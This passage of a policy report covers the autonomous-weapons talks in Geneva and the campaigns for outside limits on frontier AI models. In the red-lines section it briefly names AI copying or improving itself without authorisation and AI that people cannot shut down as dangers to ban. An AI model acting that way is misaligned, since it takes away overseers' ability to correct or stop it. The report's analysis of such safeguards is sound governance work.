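These operational limits follow from the laws of war, which require commanders to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and take precautions. Commanders can judge a particular target just before firing an ordinary gun, but they have to judge every strike an autonomous weapon might carry out before they switch it on. The limits reduce the possible strikes to a number a person can realistically assess.

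The type of target matters because the legal status of some targets changes quickly. A tank remains a military target throughout the day. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains that a civilian bus becomes one while it carries soldiers, but the bus may be carrying only civilians by the time the weapon strikes. People's status can change even faster. A soldier who is wounded or surrenders is immediately protected, but a sensor that recognises uniforms and rifles may not recognise surrender.

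Frank Sauer, a researcher at the German armed forces' university in Munich, told Defense One (2021) that the proposal was "potentially game-changing" because the ICRC had greatly influenced earlier bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines. Another expert correctly predicted that governments would start arguing about what "unpredictable" meant.

### What the limits permit

Many warships have a gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles. A loitering munition is a small aircraft with an explosive charge that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Some loitering munitions wait for an operator's order, while others can choose a target themselves. The ICRC's proposal would affect the gun and the self-targeting munition very differently:

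| Limit | Missile-defence gun | Self-targeting loitering munition |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Passes if the crew knows what will make it fire | Fails if it can learn new target profiles in flight |
| People | Passes, since it fires at missiles | A version that hunts soldiers is banned |
| Type of target | Missiles are allowed | Tanks and radars are allowed, but not buses that may carry troops |
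| Duration, area and scale | On during an attack, within the gun's short range | A short flight over a small area, with a limited number of strikes |
| Situation | Open sea, without civilian ships or aircraft nearby | An area without civilians, so not a city |
| Supervision | A sailor can stop it | An operator can call it off, or it destroys itself |

The duration and area of a weapon's operation determine how much ground its commander must check. A munition that flies at 100 kilometres an hour for two hours could reach anything within 200 kilometres, an area of more than 125,000 square kilometres, and no commander can know everything in it. If the munition has to stay within three kilometres of a chosen point, the commander needs to check only about 28 square kilometres.

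Under the proposed limits, the missile-defence gun could stay in use with little change. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, which presented the proposal, described the limits as in line with current military practice. At the time, most autonomous weapons defended ships, bases or vehicles against missiles and shells, usually away from civilians and under an operator's supervision. But armies have become interested in offensive weapons, a wider range of targets and swarms, and many of these would break the limits.

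Supervision is the hardest limit to apply to the munition because an enemy can jam its radio link. That risk is also one of the main reasons for wanting the munition to choose its own targets. The ICRC therefore requires supervision only where feasible, and otherwise wants the weapon to destroy or disable itself. This concession is sensible, but a weapon that destroys itself when an attack goes on too long can still strike the wrong target in the first few minutes.

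### From the 2013 campaign to the Geneva talks

Human Rights Watch and other organisations launched the coalition Stop Killer Robots in 2013 to campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The following year, governments began discussing them in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts took over the talks in 2017.

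The ICRC and campaign groups may attend the experts' meetings, speak and submit papers. The UN disarmament office, UNODA, lists the ICRC's paper for 2026 alongside papers from Egypt and Türkiye. But only governments decide, and they do it by consensus. One government's objection is enough to stop a proposal, even if outsiders have won over 127 others.

In December 2021, the convention's five-yearly review conference failed to agree on steps towards new law. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, as the coalition then called itself, accused the United States, Russia and a few others of holding the majority hostage.

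Supporters of a treaty then turned to the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority. Its resolutions do not bind governments, but they show how much support a proposal has. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) reports that 164 states voted for the first resolution on autonomous weapons in the Assembly's disarmament committee in November 2023. The Assembly adopted a second resolution in December 2024 with 166 votes. According to Stop Killer Robots, another received 156 votes in 2025, about four-fifths of the UN's members. The 2024 resolution opened informal talks in New York, where no single country could block the discussion and states outside the convention could take part.

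The Secretary-General and the ICRC's president had jointly asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026. The governments in Geneva instead gave their experts until 2026 to write "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. Stop Killer Robots suspected that some governments wanted such a long mandate to keep the General Assembly from acting. Support for a treaty still grew within the convention. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. A year later the number had risen to 76, including 70 of the convention's 128 members.

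### Wording that came from outsiders

The experts worked on a draft that their Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), as the expert group titled its draft of 18 December 2025, contains several ideas from the ICRC's proposal:

| Subject | ICRC, May 2021 | Draft, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable weapons | Ban weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain | Ban use when users cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the laws of war require |
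| Weapons used against people | Ban | No ban |
| Type of target | For example, only military objectives by nature | States should restrict use to "military objects" |
| Duration, area and scale | Limit all three | States should limit them, for example by duration, "geographical scope" and number of engagements |
| Situation of use | For example, only where there are no civilians | States should set a perimeter that makes harm to civilians less likely |
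| Supervision | Effective supervision, timely intervention and deactivation | Timely deactivation, self-destruction or both |

The clause on scale borrows most clearly from the ICRC. It lists types of targets, duration and geographical scope in the ICRC's order and almost in its words. The experts had already used similar language in their 2023 report, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The ICRC had published its wording two years before that report, but many governments also supported these limits, so it did not get them into the text alone.

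The draft's wording is also much weaker than the ICRC's proposal. Under the draft, states "should" take the measures on scale, targets and supervision, whereas the ICRC wanted binding limits. The draft's term "military objects" could include a bus with soldiers on board, which the ICRC's "military objectives by nature" would exclude.

Stop Killer Robots and its member Article 36 had long campaigned for "meaningful human control". The December draft requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The coalition can claim much of the credit for the idea that some human control is necessary, but "context-appropriate" lets each army argue that its own context needs very little. At the March 2026 session, Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomed the statement that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines. Governments had agreed to similar wording in 2019, so the coalition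 was defending existing language.

The text changed again in 2026. In January some participants complained that earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability had disappeared (Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*). By July the draft again required these qualities, along with explainability, but no longer restricted the types of target. In August the ICRC endorsed the draft as a basis for negotiation and proposed banning weapons triggered by the presence of people and restoring the restriction of targets to military objectives by nature.

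Governments instead weakened the text in the last week. Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The final report of 4 September omits references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethical considerations, and how weapons are designed and developed. The draft had referred to international law in general, but the final report applies only the laws of war. This excludes human rights law, which matters if police acquire such weapons.

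In a transcript published by the United Nations, the chair explained that the agreed description of an autonomous weapon excludes weapons sent against a specific group of targets that the attackers have chosen themselves. It would cover a munition looking for any tank in an area, but not one sent to destroy a particular column of tanks. The distinction is reasonable, because in the second case a person has chosen what to attack. But it leaves a potentially large gap, since an army could try to avoid the rules by defining its "specific group" very broadly.

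### The decision of 21 November 2026

The review conference in November was to decide what to do with the experts' text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank during the week:

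1. A clear majority supported negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol".
3. During Friday night, the majority accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.
4. At about two in the morning, the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both.
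5. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Magnus Løvold is not neutral, because he works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty. But the conference's president, Julien Thöni, also said that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate" (The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026)).

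The 128 countries agreed to develop an international instrument on autonomous weapons over the next two years. They did not decide whether it would be a binding treaty with bans or a set of recommendations, and any country can still block either one. Thöni expects the work to establish which weapons governments can forbid and which they can only regulate.

About 100 states support binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel oppose them (The Straits Times, *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline*, 2026). Russia and the United States argue that existing law is sufficient (Al-Monitor, 2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, November 2026). At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia said that each state should decide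 how to exercise human control, and that discussing the subject in any other forum would be counterproductive (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Russia may prefer the current forum because it has a veto there and can block new limits.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down". Both descriptions are defensible, because the governments had agreed for the first time to develop an instrument on these weapons but had not committed to the treaty that campaigners wanted.

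Løvold thinks supporters must now work outside the convention, as many governments did to ban landmines. The convention restricted landmines in 1980 and tightened its rules in 1996, but many governments still found them too weak. In 1997 they agreed a complete ban on anti-personnel mines in a separate treaty. Supporters could agree a separate treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia's permission, but it would bind only the countries that joined it.

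### Would a ban make war less precise?

The military case for autonomy is that it can make attacks more accurate. A machine does not panic or get tired, and a munition that recognises a radar may destroy it with one small charge where artillery would need dozens of shells. Russia told the September meeting that it saw great advantages in these weapons, including in complying with the laws of war.

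However, precision does not ensure that a weapon selects the right target. A precise munition that misidentifies a school bus as a troop carrier will still hit the bus. The ICRC adds that war is a bad environment for sensors and software because the enemy will try to deceive, jam or hack them, so peacetime tests may overstate how well they work.

The argument about precision is also a weak objection to the actual proposal, which would still let a predictable munition hunt radars in an area without civilians. Autonomy is most likely to improve precision there, since a radar has a distinctive signal and cannot surrender. The proposal would restrict armies mainly by banning autonomous attacks on people. Opponents of that ban would need evidence that a machine can reliably tell a fighter from a farmer with a rifle, or from a fighter who has just surrendered.

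Opponents also warn that only law-abiding states would observe a ban. If democracies give up a useful weapon and their enemies keep it, civilians may be no safer and the democracies may lose.

The ICRC replies with examples of earlier bans. Governments renounced certain exploding bullets in 1868 and banned blinding laser weapons in 1995. Both bans worked well, partly because no army had yet used the weapons in battle and so had none to give up. The ban on anti-personnel mines is a harder case because major military powers have been reluctant to give them up before their rivals do, but the number of victims has still fallen greatly since the treaty.

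Autonomous weapons now resemble mines more than blinding lasers, because armies have already used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, and activists say that drones have chosen and struck targets by themselves in a few cases. Full compliance with a treaty is therefore unlikely. The experience with mines suggests that a treaty could still save many lives, for instance by discouraging companies from mass-producing weapons that armed groups could buy. Countries that joined could also keep their missile defences and autonomous anti-tank weapons, so they would give up much less than the objection implies.

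### A developer's attempt to set the limit

Anthropic tried to limit military use of AI from inside the industry by asking the American government for assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, as The Next Web recounts in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

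Unlike the ICRC, Anthropic had a product that the military wanted, and it could refuse to supply that product without the assurances. But the Pentagon can buy from Anthropic's competitors, so the assurances would have restricted only Anthropic's models. A treaty would cover every autonomous weapon of every country that joined, whoever made the software.

Anthropic has had mixed results in court. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). Anthropic asked the full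 appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

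## Outside demands for limits on the most powerful AI models

Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for more than ten years. They have done much less about the most powerful general-purpose AI models, and the companies that develop them mostly decide for themselves which dangers are too great. Even the European code of practice lets each provider write its own criteria for acceptable risk. Campaigners and scientists have tried to influence these decisions with open letters, report cards and public criticism.

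### What companies promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Samsung, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to publish safety frameworks. According to a UK government press release, the companies would explain in these frameworks when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" and how they would stay below that threshold. A company that could not stay below it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies would define the thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate.

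The companies could choose whom to trust. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they also agreed to explain how, "if at all", governments, civil society, academics and the public help to assess the risks and the framework. A company that consulted none of these groups could therefore meet this commitment by saying so.

At the same summit, 27 governments agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, for instance for models that could help someone acquire chemical or biological weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. These thresholds would have given the companies an outside standard to meet, but governments have not produced them.

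Companies have instead written capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before extra safeguards are necessary. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) identifies these as the most common way developers express what risk they will accept. One company's threshold, for example, is an AI that could guide a non-expert through reliably making and using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Its staff can test for that ability, but the threshold does not specify what chance of a catastrophe the company will accept.

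Since Seoul, companies have published more about outsiders checking their work than about outsiders choosing the thresholds. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for instance, has rules for external review of the company's risk reports, in which reviewers can criticise the company's reasoning only after it is complete. The rules cover how to select the reviewers, what access they get and what a review contains.

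At the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) brought Google DeepMind and Meta together with outside groups such as SaferAI to discuss thresholds. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that participants agreed civil society and the public should help set the thresholds. It does not mention any company changing a threshold as a result.

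### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

Anthropic made one of the firmest promises of this kind in 2023, before Seoul. Its policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research group GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. GovAI adds that such frameworks have served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the EU.

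On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released a new version without this commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger and the new system as more flexible. One executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) said the new version would keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

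The executive's argument is worth taking seriously, because if the most cautious company stops and the others continue, less careful developers may build equally dangerous models. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and it gave up the promise when competitors were moving fast, which is when a commitment to pause matters most.

Anthropic could replace its policy by publishing a new one, and no outsider could prevent the change. The policy was voluntary, unlike Detroit's settlement on face recognition, which a court enforces.

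### How Britain limits the risk of industrial disasters

In other dangerous industries, companies do not usually decide alone what level of risk is acceptable. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, found that government agencies commonly define that level in nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines (*Establishing AI risk thresholds*).

Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has published such a limit for large industrial sites. Under HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, some risks are unacceptable whatever the benefits. Others are tolerable if the operator keeps them as low as reasonably practicable, and the smallest are broadly acceptable. For a chemical plant next to a housing estate, an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year.

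HSE gives no figure there for larger accidents, but one can extend the limit by keeping the number of deaths multiplied by the frequency constant:

**50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01, so the limit for N deaths is 0.01/N a year**

The limit for an accident with 5,000 deaths is 1 in 500,000 a year. This calculation counts one such accident as equal to a hundred accidents with 50 deaths each. Many people would consider the single disaster worse, because it could destroy a whole town. If the limit instead falls with the square of the number of deaths, it becomes 1 in 50 million a year.

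The original figure came from a political decision. Experts studied the industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames, and estimated the risk to the people living nearby. Parliament discussed the reports, and after the operators made improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE based its criterion on that judgement. Britons who thought the risk too high could at least identify the politicians who had accepted it and vote against them.

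The limit is less strict than it looks. HSE calls its criteria guidelines and warns that this one may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites that handle dangerous substances, says the regulator does not enforce reductions in purely societal risk, meaning the risk of many deaths at once rather than a high risk to any one person. It says operators should make the cheaper improvements voluntarily.

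### Why a number is harder to apply to AI

Engineers can estimate how often a storage tank will leak because they have records of thousands of tanks. Aircraft designers have similar records, and American regulators require that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing be expected no more than once in a billion flight hours. At the Paris meeting, participants thought such numbers would be hard to set for AI because the systems are new, keep changing, have many uses and have caused few recorded disasters. Others pointed out that the nuclear industry was also new when people began discussing its thresholds.

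To see what a regulator would need to know, suppose 20 groups a year try to make a biological weapon that would kill 5,000 people, and a new model improves their chances. The regulator allows the model to add a risk of at most 1 in 500,000 a year.

| Each group's chance without the model | Each group's chance with the model | Added risk a year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,500 | 200 times the limit |
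| 1 in 10 million | 1.5 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million | Half the limit |

No practical test could distinguish the two rows. If 1,000 volunteers tried a harmless version of the task with the model's help and all of them failed, the regulator could be 95% confident only that the chance of success was below about 3 in 1,000. Nobody knows how many groups would try, either.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies use both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A risk threshold states how likely a given level of harm is allowed to be. It is the more principled limit, but a capability threshold is easier to test. Companies would therefore define risk thresholds first, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. The paper describes regulators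 as the most legitimate actors to set the risk thresholds.

This has the advantage of separating a question for society (how many deaths to risk) from a question for specialists (what a model can do). But someone still has to estimate how many deaths a capability could cause, and a company making that estimate can choose convenient assumptions. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests using several criteria together when no single measure is reliable, which would at least make it harder for a model to pass because of one wrong estimate.

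Many developers avoid the question of total risk by considering only "marginal risk", the difference in risk a model makes compared with a baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that companies choose different baselines. If the baseline is whatever competitors already sell, ten companies in turn could each release a slightly more dangerous model and truthfully report a small increase, while the total risk kept growing. HSE's criterion applies to the whole risk of an industrial activity, so a chemical company cannot meet it by showing that its newest tank adds little risk.

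### Who experts think should set the thresholds

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 to 2. The experts most strongly rejected letting AI companies alone set thresholds (−1.43). They also disagreed, less strongly, with letting governments alone set them (−0.42). They preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08).

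They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system exceeds a threshold (1.56), and next most strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). They also wanted thresholds to be enforceable (1.46). Yet they were evenly balanced on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release (0.00), mainly because they did not trust the risk estimates. If the block isn't automatic, someone has to make the final decision, and the company will usually make it unless there is a law.

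The experts valued input from academics most (1.43) and from the public least (0.66). They rated input from the people most affected by the risks (1.04) slightly below input from AI companies (1.12). Some argued that laypeople lack the technical knowledge to contribute much. Technical knowledge matters less for deciding what chance of an epidemic is worth taking, which the participants in Paris acknowledged is a value judgement.

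The survey is obviously biased because it asked specialists how much specialists should contribute. Schuett and colleagues also point out that its many questions about thresholds may have suggested that thresholds are desirable.

### The call for red lines

Three public appeals in 2025 and 2026 sought stricter limits than the companies had set for themselves. The French centre CeSIA and The Future Society, which had both campaigned over the European code, organised the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. They launched it on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, with the backing of more than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations, according to a post on the OECD's AI website. The list of supporters has since grown to over 300 people and 90 organisations, including former heads of state, Nobel laureates and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

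The signatories asked governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. A red line here means a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. The campaign does not endorse any particular red lines and leaves their definition to scientists and diplomats, but it gives examples:

- Nobody may delegate the decision to launch nuclear weapons to an AI.
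- Nobody may develop an AI that can copy itself or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation.
- Nobody may develop an AI that people cannot immediately shut down if they lose control of it.
- Nobody may release, without controls, AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure.

The organisers suggest that an international body, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, could check compliance.

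They report contacts with diplomats from more than 20 countries and say the same six dangers, including loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction, came up in each of six workshops. Senior UN officials have since asked for something similar. In September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for agreed red lines (Stanciuc's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026)). On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop within a year a framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He thought they could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*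 (2026)).

Guterres had to ask because governments had not made the agreement that the campaign wanted. His timetable runs to late 2027, a year after the campaign's deadline. The campaign may have helped make red lines a familiar idea among diplomats, but the UN was already working on AI, so the campaign's influence on Guterres is uncertain.

### The statements on superintelligence and on Anthropic

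In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories called for a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be developed safely and controllably and the public strongly supported doing so. More than 100,000 people signed, including Prince Harry, Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

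Requiring public support would give ordinary people something close to a veto, which neither the Seoul commitments nor the call for red lines offers. But the statement is only a few lines long and does not specify how to measure that support. An opinion poll, a referendum and a vote in parliament could easily produce different results. No government appears to have adopted the ban.

The third appeal was directed at one company, Anthropic. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. Signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, according to The Next Web's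 *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). Six days after the statement was published, the center's newsletter *AISN #86* (November 2026) reported more than 1,000 signatures.

The statement judges a company but sets no limit on its models. An obvious response would be for Anthropic to restore its promise to pause. The statement had a practical advantage over the other two appeals because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company in that position has more reason to care about its reputation than a government has to answer an open letter. But Anthropic does not appear to have restored the promise in the weeks that followed.

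### Grading the companies

Outside groups also put pressure on developers by comparing them. The Future of Life Institute collects evidence for its *AI Safety Index* from public documents and an optional company questionnaire. A panel of independent experts then grades each company in six areas, such as risk assessment, current harms and governance.

In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers Z.ai and DeepSeek received a D, and Alibaba a D−. No company scored above a D in existential safety, which includes plans for keeping control of AI that is more capable than people.

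Anthropic had the highest score of the eight companies in that edition, and less than a year later Max Tegmark, the institute's president, signed the statement that Anthropic is not a safe company. These positions are compatible because the highest score was only a C+, and the index came out before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. But a customer who looks only at the ranking could mistake first place for evidence that the company is safe.

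*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores only the companies' written frameworks, point by point. One company received 25% for defining its risk tolerance in words, because its capability thresholds only implied one. That item counts for a third of the company's overall score for defining a risk tolerance, which was 8%, so it must have earned almost nothing for the rest. The assessors recommended that the company state the maximum risk it would accept in each area, ideally as a probability and an amount of harm. HSE's criterion for industrial accidents has this form.

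Such scores give journalists, customers and lawmakers something specific to ask about. But companies can raise their scores by writing good documents, which is easier than making safe models. The ranking also depends on the weights the graders choose.

There is little evidence that grades have changed companies' behaviour. Several companies have published or expanded their frameworks, but they may have done so because California law now requires large developers to publish one, and the Seoul commitments and the European code also call for them.

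### OpenAI and Anthropic on a shared ceiling

In November 2026 OpenAI itself proposed limits. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that Pachocki, who had signed the call for red lines, wanted the whole industry to adopt limits based on a measure called perplexity. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, followed on 30 November with an essay proposing evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before each step up, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reported that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people's own capabilities grew.

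Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text after its first stage of training. At a perplexity of 2, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports OpenAI's results as loss, the logarithm of perplexity. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once loss reached about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that companies not cross a first limit until their methods for monitoring AI behaviour have reached a concrete milestone.

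A single number has advantages over a phrase such as "loss of control". A company can calculate the number before a model has finished training or been given access to anything, and cannot easily dispute its meaning.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with his company's own figures and two main objections:

- **The scores are not comparable.** Each company tests its models on its own private computer code. If one company's code is more repetitive, its models will predict it more easily, and the company will reach the ceiling with a weaker model.
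- **The measure misses later training.** Companies improve a model further by rewarding it for good results, a method called reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. A limit on the first stage alone would encourage companies to do more of the second, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

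Both objections are strong. Companies could meet the first by testing all models on the same secret text, held by a third party. The second is harder to meet because that would require a different measure, or an additional limit on what models can do once all their training is finished.

Outsiders have hardly any part in this exchange. The Rupture Brief found no outside verifier or government overseer in OpenAI's essays, while Kaplan's post raised the possibility of evaluators who work inside the companies. These evaluators could check whether a company had reached the ceiling, which would satisfy the experts' strongest demand in Schuett and colleagues' survey. But neither the evaluators nor the public would choose the ceiling, although Altman and Brockman's essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, is about people in general.

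The exchange does help campaigners. In February Anthropic said it could not hold back alone, and by December both companies were discussing how all developers might hold back together. Governments that want to set a limit can also no longer assume the leading developers will oppose every version of it. But so far the companies have published only essays, which bind them even less than the Seoul commitments did.

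### Objections to the campaigns

**The limits are vague.** Under a ban on AI that improves itself "without explicit human authorization", a company could arguably comply by having a manager approve an AI's plan to design its own successor. The red lines organisers reply that an appeal has to establish the principle and that experts can define the details later. Many treaties begin this way, but the details may also remove most of the limit. In the weapons talks, campaigners' "meaningful human control" became "context-appropriate" control. The campaign would be stronger if it endorsed even one red line with a test that a model could fail.

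The signatories are asking governments to limit the most powerful AI models, as any citizen may. It would be a serious problem if they were setting the limits themselves, because nobody elected them and a Nobel Prize in chemistry does not qualify anyone to decide what risks other people should bear. The companies now set the limits, and they have no more of a mandate than the signatories do.

A more practical difficulty is that the governments with the most power over developers may ignore these demands. The organisers cite the treaty against anti-personnel mines, but that treaty could protect people in member countries even though the largest military powers did not join. A treaty on frontier AI without the United States and China would leave out nearly all the leading developers, although members could bar non-compliant companies' models from their markets.

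**Safety groups have their own interests.** Most of the Future of Life Institute's wealth comes from one cryptocurrency donation made in 2021 by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum. The red lines site lists Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, as an adviser to xAI, which competes with Anthropic, and to the data company Scale AI. He has reportedly taken a salary of one dollar from each and no shares in xAI. Readers of a statement that attacks Anthropic should still know about the connection. It does not make the statement wrong, since anyone can confirm that Anthropic dropped its promise. The graders' independence matters more for the grades, because those depend on judgement.

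**Catastrophic risk crowds out present harms.** In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers replied that the letter ignored harms AI was already causing, such as the exploitation of workers and the growing power of a few companies. The European code gives some support to this worry, since the four risks it requires companies to assess do not include discrimination.

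Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi's 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more in any case. However, legislators and company safety teams have less time than survey participants and may have to choose between the two.

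The red lines campaign includes mass surveillance and AI-generated child sexual abuse material among its examples, so one campaign can cover both kinds of concern. But people who already suffer from AI systems have had little part in writing these appeals. The organisers invited individuals and organisations "of significant standing or achievement" to sign, which leaves out most of the people harmed by a welfare algorithm or a false face match.
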